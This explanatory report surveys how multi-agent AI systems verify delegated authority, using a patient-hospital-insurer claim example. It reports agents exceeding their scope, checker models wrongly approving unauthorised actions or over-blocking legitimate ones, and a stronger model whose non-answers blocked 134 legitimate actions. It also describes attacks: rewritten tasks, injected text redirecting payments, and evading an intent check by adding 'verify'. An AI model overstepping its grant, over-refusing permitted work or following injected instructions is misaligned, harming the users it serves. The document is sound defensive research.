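The insurer's agent must always check every grant, not just the latest. Laws and colleagues compare two options for the agents before it. Under "sender verification", each agent checks only the signature of the agent directly before it. Under "full-trace verification", each agent checks every signature and link back to the user.

Full checking at every hop repeats a lot of work. In a chain of five handoffs, the first receiver checks one grant, the second checks two, and so on, for a total of 15 checks. If only the last receiver checks the whole chain, the total is five. But each check is cheap:

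| System | Time to verify a chain |
|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | 0.15 ms for three levels |
| *AIP* | Under 1 ms for five levels |
| *Interoperable Architecture* | 7 ms with no delegation, about 51 ms for three levels |

The slowest of these, from *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), adds about 14 milliseconds for each level. In experiments by Laws and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol agents took about 45 seconds per task, so even 51 milliseconds would add only about 0.1%. Laws and colleagues recommend full checking as the default because signatures take negligible time compared with the models.

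They also show what full checking can catch. One malicious agent in a team of four tried 13 kinds of attack. When it rewrote the user's task, the team failed every task that the agent took part in and that the team would otherwise have solved. Full checking catches this attack before the next agent starts work. It also catches changes to earlier results, padding that makes the task more expensive to read, and a false claim to be the coordinator, because all four attacks alter something that another party has signed.

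The other nine attacks leave every signature valid. For example, an agent that returns a wrong answer under its own name passes every check. Laws and colleagues had a language model examine the finished record, and it named the right agent in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack. But they had told it that an attack had occurred, so these figures do not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary work.

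Checking whether a grant has been revoked can take much longer than checking signatures, because the receiver may have to contact a server about each grant. Liu and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for busy systems, which can use short-lived tokens and revocation notices instead. Asor lets the receiver use a saved list of revoked tokens, which avoids the delay but may not include recent revocations.

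A single full check at the end is enough when nothing the earlier agents do would matter if the authority turned out to be invalid. For example, if several subagents inside one company draft and format a claim from material they are already allowed to read, the claims system can check the chain of authority once, before it accepts the claim. If the check fails, the company loses only the drafting work.

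Before a hospital's agent opens a patient's records to disclose a treatment to an insurer, it needs to check that the patient has authorized the disclosure. If the patient never agreed, a refusal by the insurer's agent comes too late to protect the patient's privacy, because the hospital's agent has already disclosed the treatment. Any agent that reveals private information, spends money or changes something that is hard to undo also needs to check for authorization before it acts.

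The insurer's agent must still repeat the checks before it pays, because the patient may have cancelled in the meantime and the hospital's agent may be dishonest. Only the insurer's agent should mark the patient's permission for one payment as used. If the hospital's agent did so during its own check, the insurer would reject the genuine claim as a replay.

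## Should the model or the software around it do the checking?

Most of the checks in the insurer's procedure are comparisons, which ordinary software can make. Software gives the same result for the same input, and no message from the hospital's agent can make it skip a rule. But it cannot catch a mistaken claim for Thursday's appointment if the claim matches the patient's record in every field.

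A language model could read the patient's own words, "claim back my physio", and notice that an employer had already paid for Thursday's session. It could also misread them, or believe a false explanation from another agent. Because of these risks, one position is to let fixed rules decide everything they can and treat a model's judgment as optional. The other is to let a model decide whatever the rules don't settle, which is a great deal when the request is vague.

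### Models get exact rules wrong

A policy engine is a program that applies written access rules to a request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,215 requests that such engines can decide exactly. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 84.2% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is built to apply written policies, and 69.4% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. An engine with the right rules doesn't make that mistake, so there is little reason to use a model for requests like these.

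Models are more useful when the evidence is ordinary text. A second test paired each operation, such as a refund, with four versions of the evidence. Two versions permitted the operation and two did not, for example because someone had withdrawn a delegation, so a model could not pass by learning that refunds are risky. Two of the eight set-ups judged all 160 cases correctly, and three others wrongly allowed some operations and wrongly blocked others. A filter trained to recognise harmful content let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because an unauthorised refund looks no more harmful than an authorised one.

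A second reviewer can make the results worse. On the policy-engine requests, requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree with Qwen3.5-27B prevented the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests.

A block doesn't prove that the model understood the request. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its decision, the software couldn't use at least 117 of its 160 answers because of their format. It blocked those operations, so a count of prevented attacks would have made the model look careful. Forcing the answers into a valid format made them all usable, but in one run the model then rejected a delegated refund and a clinical handoff that it had allowed when asked only for a decision.

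### Rules miss what nobody wrote down

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's standing rent payment. An attacker has added text to the notice telling the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names the tool must either allow both or block both. A rule that also specifies the payment and the recipient can allow the rent update and block the attacker's change, but somebody has to write that rule for this task.

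Ajar tests what a defence would allow by offering it calls that the agent never proposed. The five defences in the study left very different amounts of unneeded permission open. Two of them left almost the same amount, but the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent less useful.

The text of a command also does not always show what the command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to delete temporary build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code, because each project defines "clean" differently. A rule or a model that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

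Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, and a model then compares the observed effects with the user's request. If the model flags a mismatch, the software restores the earlier state. When harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But it cannot undo anything outside the isolated copy, so it switches off the network during the trial. An insurer could not use it to test a bank transfer, for example, because the transfer would take effect outside the copy.

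### What auto mode's classifier reads

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of rules and a model in combination. A second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic released it in March 2026, and it is now the default in interactive sessions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each action goes through three steps, with some exceptions:

1. Fixed rules written by the user or the organisation allow the action, block it, or require a person to confirm it.
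2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and the creation of subagents.

Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise the commands most capable of damage would never reach the classifier.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in the March version received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent wanted to run. The software removed everything else the agent had written, so that the agent could not justify an action with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removed the results of tool calls, because an attacker's text usually enters through the files and web pages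 they contain.

In Anthropic's tests of alternative inputs, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when it was also given the agent's prose and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results makes some unauthorised actions harder to detect. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* measured this effect with a range of models in a common checking procedure. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. When they could also read earlier tool results, they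 missed 4%.

As a compromise, ordinary software can look up the relevant fact and pass only that to the model. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work in a project, for example, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. An insurer's software could likewise look up which appointments the insurer has already paid for, so that its checker does not have to rely on the hospital's agent for that information.

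### Checking a subagent's task and its report

This design can fail at a handoff. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on their own computer. The orchestrator decides to delete copies on the shared server too, and tells a subagent to do it. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a classifier that compares the deletion with that message will wrongly classify it as something the user asked for.

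Auto mode reviews a delegated task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. If the task goes beyond the request, the classifier can block the delegation. This helps most when the orchestrator describes the dangerous step in the task. A vague task such as "tidy the repository" could pass, and the classifier would then judge the subagent's later choices against the orchestrator's wording.

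The classifier reviews the handoff again when the subagent finishes. A harmless task can go wrong halfway through if the subagent reads a malicious file, so this review covers everything the subagent did. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the results, with a security warning at the top. The orchestrator keeps any useful work but has to heed the warning, and Wang and Mannby found that orchestrators sometimes fail to act on a problem that a subagent's report mentions.

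Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes the same two reviews and a check on each action the subagent takes between them. The classifier now also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives the subagent's report with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

The same problem would arise if the hospital's agent treated a message from the patient's agent as the patient's own words. "File a claim for Thursday" would look like the patient's decision, even if the patient's agent had picked the day.

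### How often the classifier was wrong

Anthropic published results from three tests in March:

| Test | Number of actions | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

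The 17% figure is the most relevant to authority, but it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. On its own, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous ones through.

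Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a comparison with human reviewers. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither this account nor the March one gives a separate error rate for the reviews at the start and end of a subagent's work, so it is unclear how often these reviews catch a task the user never asked for.

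### Mistaking one approval for another

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. According to Anthropic, the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and stops before checking whether the approval covers this action and its consequences. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

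In the reimbursement case, the equivalent mistake would be for a checker to treat the patient's approval of a pharmacy claim last week as consent to Tuesday's physiotherapy claim.

The classifier's current rules, as documented by Anthropic, require an approval to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. No approval can override certain "hard deny" rules, such as the one against sending private data outside.

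All of these, including the hard-deny rules, are still written instructions that a model has to interpret. The same is true of limits that a user states in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier rereads that message at every check, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic advises organisations to write a separate deny rule, which the software applies before it consults the classifier.

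Often the checker has no written rule to interpret. The November study of permission checkers used requests that deliberately left their limits unclear, and Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended scope. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Writing the rules down reduced Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions from 67%, measured in a repeat test, to 8%, and it also helped Codex.

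Replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not solve the problem. Misses seemed to fall from 10 of 24 to 1, but blocked legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Opus 5.5 had declined to answer every time a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats no answer as a block.

Codex's checker had a different fault. It rates how well the request authorises an action and how much harm the action could do. With the limits written out, it gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A claim five euros over the patient's limit does little harm, but the patient still hasn't authorised it. Ordinary software could prevent this by refusing any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever the risk.

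### Can software verify intent?

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, gives fixed rules a much larger role. The system is designed for chains of agents in US government work, such as processing disability benefits. A central service issues every delegation token and checks seven properties. Six of them are deterministic, meaning that fixed rules give a definite answer, and one is probabilistic:

| Property | What the service checks |
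|---|---|
| Narrowing | No grant is wider than the one before it |
| Policy preservation | Rules attached to the first grant still apply to every later one |
| Traceability | Each action leads back through linked records to the person who started the task |
| Containment | After a violation, revocation limits what the rest of the chain can do |
| Allowed calls | Each request to other software is on a list for the agent's scope |
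| Allowed outputs | Each result is of a permitted type |
| Intent preservation (probabilistic) | The subtask is consistent with the original request |

The intent check first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. The service overrules a finding of contradiction if the text contains ordinary work words, such as "verify", and no suspicious ones. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker who knows the rule could exploit it by adding "verify" to a harmful request.

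Patil argues that no deterministic method can judge intent in ordinary language without ever making a mistake. The argument draws partly on Rice's theorem, which proves that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Patil acknowledges that this is only an analogy, because a sentence describing a task is not a program. Even for programs, the theorem rules out only a method that works in every case, not reliable checks on a restricted set of tasks.

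The other part has eight instructions, each with an innocent and a harmful reading. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", for instance, could mean supporting veterans or selling their data to insurers. These examples are convincing, but they support a different conclusion, which is that the checker needs more information, such as who the partners are or what the principal says when asked. If the same words fit both intentions, neither a probabilistic model nor a person can tell from the words alone which one is meant.

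Patil also states that the argument does not apply if instructions have to follow a formal grammar. A structured grant roughly meets this condition. If the patient picks Tuesday's appointment from a list, the choice becomes a field that software can compare exactly. Somebody still has to turn the patient's wishes into that field correctly, but that difficulty now comes at the start of the chain, where the patient can be asked.

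In Patil's main evaluation, the full system stopped all 150 attacks and wrongly blocked none of 366 legitimate steps. The results for the separate checks are more revealing:

| Checks in use | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% |
| Allowed calls | 86.7% |
| Allowed outputs | 13.3% |
| Allowed calls and outputs | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The intent check added nothing to the final score, although it stopped some attacks earlier, before the agent received a token. Training its model on 190 examples of government delegation raised detection of malicious requests from 1.7% to 88.3%. The intent check caught only 13% of carefully paraphrased attacks.

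The perfect score is weak evidence about real attacks, because Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and built each type of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. Another 45 attacks using different strategies also failed, but they mostly tested the fixed rules with tricks such as altered web addresses. Patil also used a program to check 2.7 million states of a formal model of the six deterministic properties, and it found no violations. That supports the design, but the code could still contain a bug, and anyone who took over the central service could defeat all seven checks.

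The more serious gap is that SentinelAgent can miss an attack that uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of result and sounds innocent. For example, an agent with permission to look up benefit records could use them to profile applicants by ethnicity. SentinelAgent also does not yet record what the citizen consented to. In the reimbursement example, a claim for Thursday would pass all six deterministic checks if the grant said only "one physiotherapy claim". It would probably pass the intent check too, since claiming for physiotherapy does not contradict "claim back my physio".

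### A division of labour

The evidence supports giving each kind of check the questions it can answer:

| Layer | What it should decide | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in software | Identity, signatures, narrowing, amounts, expiry, revocation and repeated use | What the principal meant, and any limit that nobody wrote down |
| A trial run in isolation | What a command changes on the computer | Effects outside the isolated copy, such as payments and sent messages |
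| A separate model | Whether a task or action follows from the principal's words | Facts missing from its input, and intentions the words do not reveal |
| The principal | Which of several possible meanings is right | Technical effects that nobody has explained |

The software's refusals should be final. If the insurer's rules reject a 150-euro claim because the grant is limited to 120 euros, no model should be able to approve it on the grounds that the patient would surely agree. A model's approval should only let through actions that the rules already permit.

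A model's objection needs more careful handling, because a model with an absolute veto can block a lot of legitimate work, as gpt-oss-safeguard did. If the model objects because the principal's meaning is unclear, it is usually better to pause and ask the principal. The question should name the exact action, so that the answer cannot be mistaken for consent to something else.

The check on intent should also happen as early in the chain as possible. The insurer's agent receives a record of the patient's permission, not the conversation that produced it, so even an excellent model there has little evidence of what the patient meant. The patient's agent has the patient's words and calendar. It can notice the two appointments, ask which one the patient means, and write "Tuesday" into the grant. Ordinary software at the hospital and the insurer can then reject a claim for Thursday.

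## How should an agent treat results and approvals that another agent reports?

Once the insurer's agent has decided on the claim, it sends its answer back through the hospital's agent to the patient's agent. Authority passes only in the other direction, from the patient towards the insurer. The answer is just information that the insurer will pay 95 euros. It can't give the patient's agent permission to do anything new, because the insurer's agent has no authority over the patient's other affairs.

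Results often contain instructions, and many of them are useful. If the insurer's agent replies, "Claim incomplete. Resubmit with the invoice number," the hospital's agent can do this, because the patient has already given permission to file one claim and the first attempt never went through. If the reply is "Send the patient's full medical history," the hospital's agent should refuse or ask, because the patient's permission doesn't cover that. In both cases the permission has to come from the patient, and the hospital's agent should treat the reply only as information about what the insurer wants.

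### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, explicitly applies this rule to agents. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Another AI can be an operator or user, because these roles depend on a party's place in the conversation, not on whether it is human. A Claude orchestrator therefore acts as operator, user, or both for its Claude subagents, and they should normally follow its instructions. The subagents' output is "conversational input", like documents and search results, and Claude should treat any instruction in it as information.

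An agent should still take into account an instruction that it doesn't follow. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to do what the user asked. If a subagent sent to add up invoices returns a total and also recommends turning off the spending alerts, the recommendation may be a sign that the subagent has read a malicious file.

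Agents that work for somebody else, such as an insurer's agent when Claude is negotiating for the patient, are "non-principal agents". Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and can become suspicious if they act with ill intent.

Anthropic also says that if text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, and nothing verifies this, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. Claude can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious, because it would follow those from the user anyway.

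OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), reaches a similar result by ranking messages. OpenAI's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's earlier messages have no authority by default. A subagent's report that arrives as a tool output therefore has no authority over the orchestrator, and neither does the orchestrator's own earlier note that "the user agreed."

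A user can lend authority to a tool output, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's files. OpenAI asks the model to judge such instructions case by case:

- ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk;
- ask about those that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects;
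- otherwise make a best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

Even explicit permission has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The assistant should ask the user to confirm before it changes anything.

A weakness of ranking messages by type is that the developer's software assigns the types. OpenAI describes the user type as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If the software delivers a subagent's report as a user message, the model may give the report the user's authority. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted material in a marked block or a structured format such as JSON, which the model should treat as quoted text.

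The Model Spec has stricter rules for subagents than the constitution's passage on orchestrators. The assistant may create subagents only if its instructions explicitly authorise this. It must ensure that they, and any subagents they create, work under the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop. Keeping the same scope satisfies the rule of narrowing, but the orchestrator doesn't have to give a subagent a narrower scope than its own. For example, OpenAI lets subagents in a test version of its multi-agent software share all the tools available to the original request.

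Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope, even when exceeding the current one seems to be in the user's interest. A subagent's report that "we now have permission to do more" is therefore not enough.

These details come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated the spec on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, among others. The notes mention no change to the rules on subagents or tool outputs, but they refer to a few small changes without describing them.

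*Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude may fall short of it, and OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In Lia and Dipta's tests, agents often let a user's contact change the task, and both companies' models made this mistake.

Software can limit the damage when a model obeys the wrong message. OpenAI uses a mechanism called Safe Url to detect when an agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Claude Code's auto mode, as described earlier, reviews a subagent's work before the orchestrator uses the result.

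### When an agent reports an approval

"The manager approved this" is a statement about something that happened elsewhere, often from an agent that could not have given the approval itself. In the earlier case of the 135-euro invoice, for example, the hospital's agent asks for more authority and the patient's agent replies, "The patient approved 135 euros." Neither agent's grant goes above 120, so the message is useful only if the patient really did agree, and there are several ways it could be wrong:

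| Problem | What might have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The patient's agent never asked | The absence of any question to the patient |
| Misremembered | The patient wrote "135 sounds high, let me check", and a summary turned this into a yes | The patient's own words |
| Stale | The patient agreed on Wednesday and withdrew on Thursday | The current status of the approval |
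| True of a different action | The patient agreed to pay the hospital 135 euros, not to claim it from the insurer | The exact request the patient saw |

An approval can also be genuine but come from someone without the authority to give it. If a manager can approve refunds of only up to 100 euros, the manager's approval doesn't authorize a 400-euro refund any more than the agent's own approval would.

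An agent can report something false without being dishonest. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a fault in a company's AI platform. When a user entered a shared workspace, the software was supposed to restrict the session to that workspace. Sometimes this step failed, but the software still reported success. Users kept working, believing the restriction was in force, and the audit record showed a delegation that had never happened. The engineers fixed the fault by making entry fail whenever the restriction failed.

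A report doesn't become more likely to be true when several agents repeat it. If the patient's agent tells the hospital's agent that the patient approved 135 euros, and the hospital's agent tells a billing agent, the billing agent has one secondhand report. Each agent should keep the source in the message. The next agent can judge the evidence from "The patient's agent reported on Thursday at 10:15 that the patient had approved 135 euros", but not from "Approved: 135 euros", which doesn't show who reported the approval.

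The receiving agent has four options, in rising order of cost:

1. Treat the message as a report. The hospital's agent records it and continues only with work that its existing grant covers.
2. Look for corroborating records, such as a log of what the patient clicked. The log must belong to a system that the reporting agent can't write to, or the same mistake could appear in both places.
3. Require a signed approval that names the exact action, including the appointment, amount and recipient. It should expire soon and work only once. Software can check it quickly, but somebody has to set up the signing system first.
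4. Ask the approver. The patient sees the invoice and answers through a channel that the reporting agent doesn't control. This is slow, and people who get too many questions stop reading them carefully.

A check that takes more effort isn't always better. A signature proves that the patient approved something, but if the signed text is only "OK to proceed", the hospital's agent still doesn't know what the patient agreed to. Even a signed approval for exactly 135 euros may be out of date, so the agent has to check whether the patient has withdrawn it. Asking the patient can settle all of these doubts if the question names the action and the amount.

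Overslash, a permissions service that is not yet fully released, links each approval to one pending request. Its server accepts an approval only from a party above the requesting agent in the chain, with an exception for administrators, so a subagent can't get approval from another subagent at the same level. But a party higher in the chain may still lack the authority to approve a request. The patient's agent, for example, is above the hospital's agent but can't approve 135 euros, so the software must also check the approver's own limit.

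How much evidence the agent needs depends on the harm a mistaken approval could do and on whether anyone can reverse the action. For the reimbursement, a sensible minimum would be:

| Next step | Harm if the approval is wrong | Can it be undone? | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a 135-euro claim without filing it | Almost none | Yes | The report |
| Book a follow-up appointment | Small | Yes, by cancelling in time | A matching entry in the patient's consent log |
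| File the 135-euro claim | Moderate | Perhaps, until the insurer pays | A signed approval for that claim |
| Send the insurer the patient's full medical history | Serious | No | The patient's own answer |

A report is enough for drafting because drafting needs no new authority. The other steps require the patient's agreement, though weaker evidence of it can be acceptable when the stakes are low.

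Agents should treat a reported refusal differently from a reported approval. If the patient's agent reports that the patient has withdrawn permission, the hospital's agent should stop first and then check, because a short delay usually does less harm than an unwanted claim. This is the same reasoning as in Anthropic's rule on requests for more caution. The report could be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to block a genuine claim, so the hospital's agent shouldn't cancel the claim permanently until it has confirmed the withdrawal.

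### When permitted sources reveal something forbidden

A result can also disclose something its reader has no right to know, even if no agent opened a forbidden file. Tallam's main example is due diligence, the investigation a buyer carries out before buying a company. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could materially change the company's value. An orchestrator divides the request into three searches, one each for the financial records, the legal documents and a memo from the review committee. A retrieval agent can read the "deal room", where the shared documents are, but not the restricted workspace that holds the memo. A synthesis agent then combines whatever the retrieval agent found and returns a summary to the analyst.

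Suppose the accounts show that the company has just set aside 4 million euros for legal costs, and the legal documents list only one open dispute. The synthesis agent combines these facts and reports that the company expects to lose about 4 million euros in that dispute. If the restricted memo gives the same estimate, the analyst now knows the memo's most sensitive figure, even though no one opened the memo.

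Tallam calls this problem aggregation inference. If d₁ to dⱼ are the sources and f is the process that combines them, the result is:

r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ)

Permission to read each source does not establish that the analyst may see r. One cautious rule would be to show r only to people who could read every source:

Readers(r) ⊆ Readers(d₁) ∩ Readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ Readers(dⱼ)

This would catch a synthesis agent that had access to a file the analyst couldn't open. It wouldn't protect the 4-million-euro estimate if the analyst could read both the accounts and the legal documents. It would also block some harmless results, such as an average salary calculated from hundreds of confidential records. So an organisation also needs rules about which sources an agent may combine, and for whom.

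Such rules are hard to write in advance because a language model does the combining, and nobody can specify exactly what it will infer. Agents may also find new sources while they work, and the person who asked may never learn which ones they used. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

The evidence Tallam cites shows that the risk is real but doesn't measure it precisely. In one study, attackers split legitimate-looking requests into harmless-looking subtasks that together broke a security policy. They succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. But only one of the study's four kinds of attack involved combining details that could identify someone.

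Another study in Tallam's survey tested software called PCAS, which records how each message and tool result contributed to later ones and applies fixed rules to that record. Compliance with the rules rose from 48% to 93%. PCAS can enforce a ban on combining two sources, but someone must first recognise the danger and write the ban.

Leaving the memo out of the summary creates a different problem, because the analyst may think there are no other major liabilities. Tallam argues that the analyst may be entitled to a partial result, but not to one presented as complete. The synthesis agent should say that something is missing, but "I could not open the review committee's memo on expected losses" reveals that the memo exists and what it is about. If the analyst isn't supposed to know that, "Some relevant sources were outside the scope of this task" would be safer.

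### What must travel with the data

To judge a combined result, the next agent needs to know where it came from. Tallam lists four things that a system must be able to reconstruct: who started the task and what that person was entitled to see, which agent delegated to which, which agent read each source and under what permission, and which results were combined. For the due-diligence summary, a short record might look like this:

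```
result:       valuation-risk summary
requested by: analyst; may read accounts and legal documents
delegated:    orchestrator to retrieval agent, read deal room
              orchestrator to synthesis agent, combine results
read:         accounts, Tuesday 10:02, retrieval agent
              legal documents, Tuesday 10:04, retrieval agent
combined:     both sources, Tuesday 10:09, synthesis agent
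complete:     no; one source outside scope
```

The software should build this record from the actual reads, because a synthesis agent that wrote it from memory could omit a source. The record may itself be sensitive, so the analyst might receive only the summary and the note that it is incomplete.

The times matter because permission can change while agents are working. Tallam compares three moments for checking it:

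| When the software checks | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the task starts | Simple | An agent may read a file that has since become restricted |
| At each read | Catches changes before the agent opens a file | The task may fail halfway through |
| Before delivery | Stops a result that the reader may no longer see | The agents may have done the work for nothing |

Suppose the analyst leaves the project at 10:06. Both reads happened before then, so checks on the reads would pass, and only a check before delivery would stop the summary. A long or sensitive task therefore needs a check at each read and another before delivery.

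Short-lived permissions give limited protection because agents work quickly. If an agent makes v reads per second and its permission stays valid for T seconds after someone withdraws it, it can make up to v × T unauthorised reads. At ten reads per second and a five-minute lifetime, that is 3,000. Tallam cites a proposal by Vladyslav Parakhin to limit the number of actions between checks instead. If the agent had to recheck its permission after every 20 reads, it could make at most 20 unauthorised reads, however fast it worked.

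The company also needs the record after a mistake. If it discovers on Friday that the retrieval agent should never have read the legal documents, it has to find every result that used them, including later reports that quoted the summary. Without a record of how results were combined, it would have to search every document the agents produced that week.

### A permitted result can still be wrong

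Suppose the synthesis agent in the due-diligence task writes 0.4 million euros instead of 4 million. The figure is wrong even if every signature is valid and every permission is in order, including the analyst's permission to read the summary. Conversely, if a configuration error lets the retrieval agent into the restricted workspace, it may return the right figure from a memo it had no right to read.

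Software can check authority using the grants and the record of what each agent read, but someone has to compare the result with the source to check its accuracy. A signature doesn't help, because an agent can sign a result that is wrong.

Orchestrators often lack the evidence to check whether subagents' reports are accurate. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for developers, advises having subagents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output, so that the orchestrator can concentrate on requirements and decisions. This saves space, but the orchestrator can't see what a summary has left out. In another OpenAI example, two subagents each read the notes for one software release. The orchestrator must combine their results under release labels without inventing missing details. The labels show which release's notes to check if something seems wrong, but not whether a subagent read them correctly.

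It is better for the subagent to cite a source, such as a document and page number, for each important claim. The orchestrator can then open the source for the few facts that decide what happens next. In the due-diligence task, it should check the 4 million euros against the accounts but could leave a description of the company's offices unchecked. Asking a second subagent to read the same document can catch a misreading, but if the document is forged, both subagents may report the same false figure.

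An agent checking a result sometimes has no right to see its source. The patient's agent can compare the insurer's figure of 95 euros with the invoice, but it can't inspect the insurer's internal calculation. It can ask the insurer's agent for an explanation and, if the patient has allowed it, look for the payment in the patient's bank account. Until it has seen the payment, it should tell the patient that the insurer's agent has reported an approval of 95 euros, not that the insurer has paid.

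## How can an agent check authority issued by another company?

A signature is useful to the insurer's agent only if the agent has the signer's public key and a reason to believe whose key it is. Within one company, the company's own authorisation server provides that reason. The hospital and the insurer have no server in common. When the hospital's agent files the 95-euro claim, the insurer has to decide whether to believe that:

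- the public key belongs to the hospital;
- the program using the key is an agent that the hospital allows to file claims;
- the patient authorised this claim and is one of the insurer's policyholders.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because it is the hospital's statement about somebody else. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Authority* that payment systems authenticate people and devices well, but that a business usually cannot get portable evidence that the other party has current authority for one exact transaction. They work for ChainIT, which offers a system to supply that evidence, but the problem is real and older than AI agents. For example, a finance director may still hold a delegation that the company has since amended.

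### What A2A authenticates

The two agents check each other in different ways under the A2A protocol. The hospital's agent first downloads the insurer's agent card, which gives the web address to call and the login method to use. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers, explains that an attacker who replaces the card can redirect calls to another computer, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. The hospital's agent could then send the patient's invoice to an impostor.

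Version 1.0 of A2A lets the insurer sign its card. The hospital's software puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, fetches the public key that the signature refers to, and checks the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. But signing and checking are separate options in AG2's software, so a signed card gives no protection if the hospital's software never checks the signature.

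The signature can also include the address where the public key is stored. If the hospital's software accepted a key from any address, a forger could sign a false card and supply a matching key. The hospital therefore needs its own list of trusted keys or addresses. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves it to whoever operates the software to set that list and decide what to do when a check fails. Even a valid signature shows only who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since.

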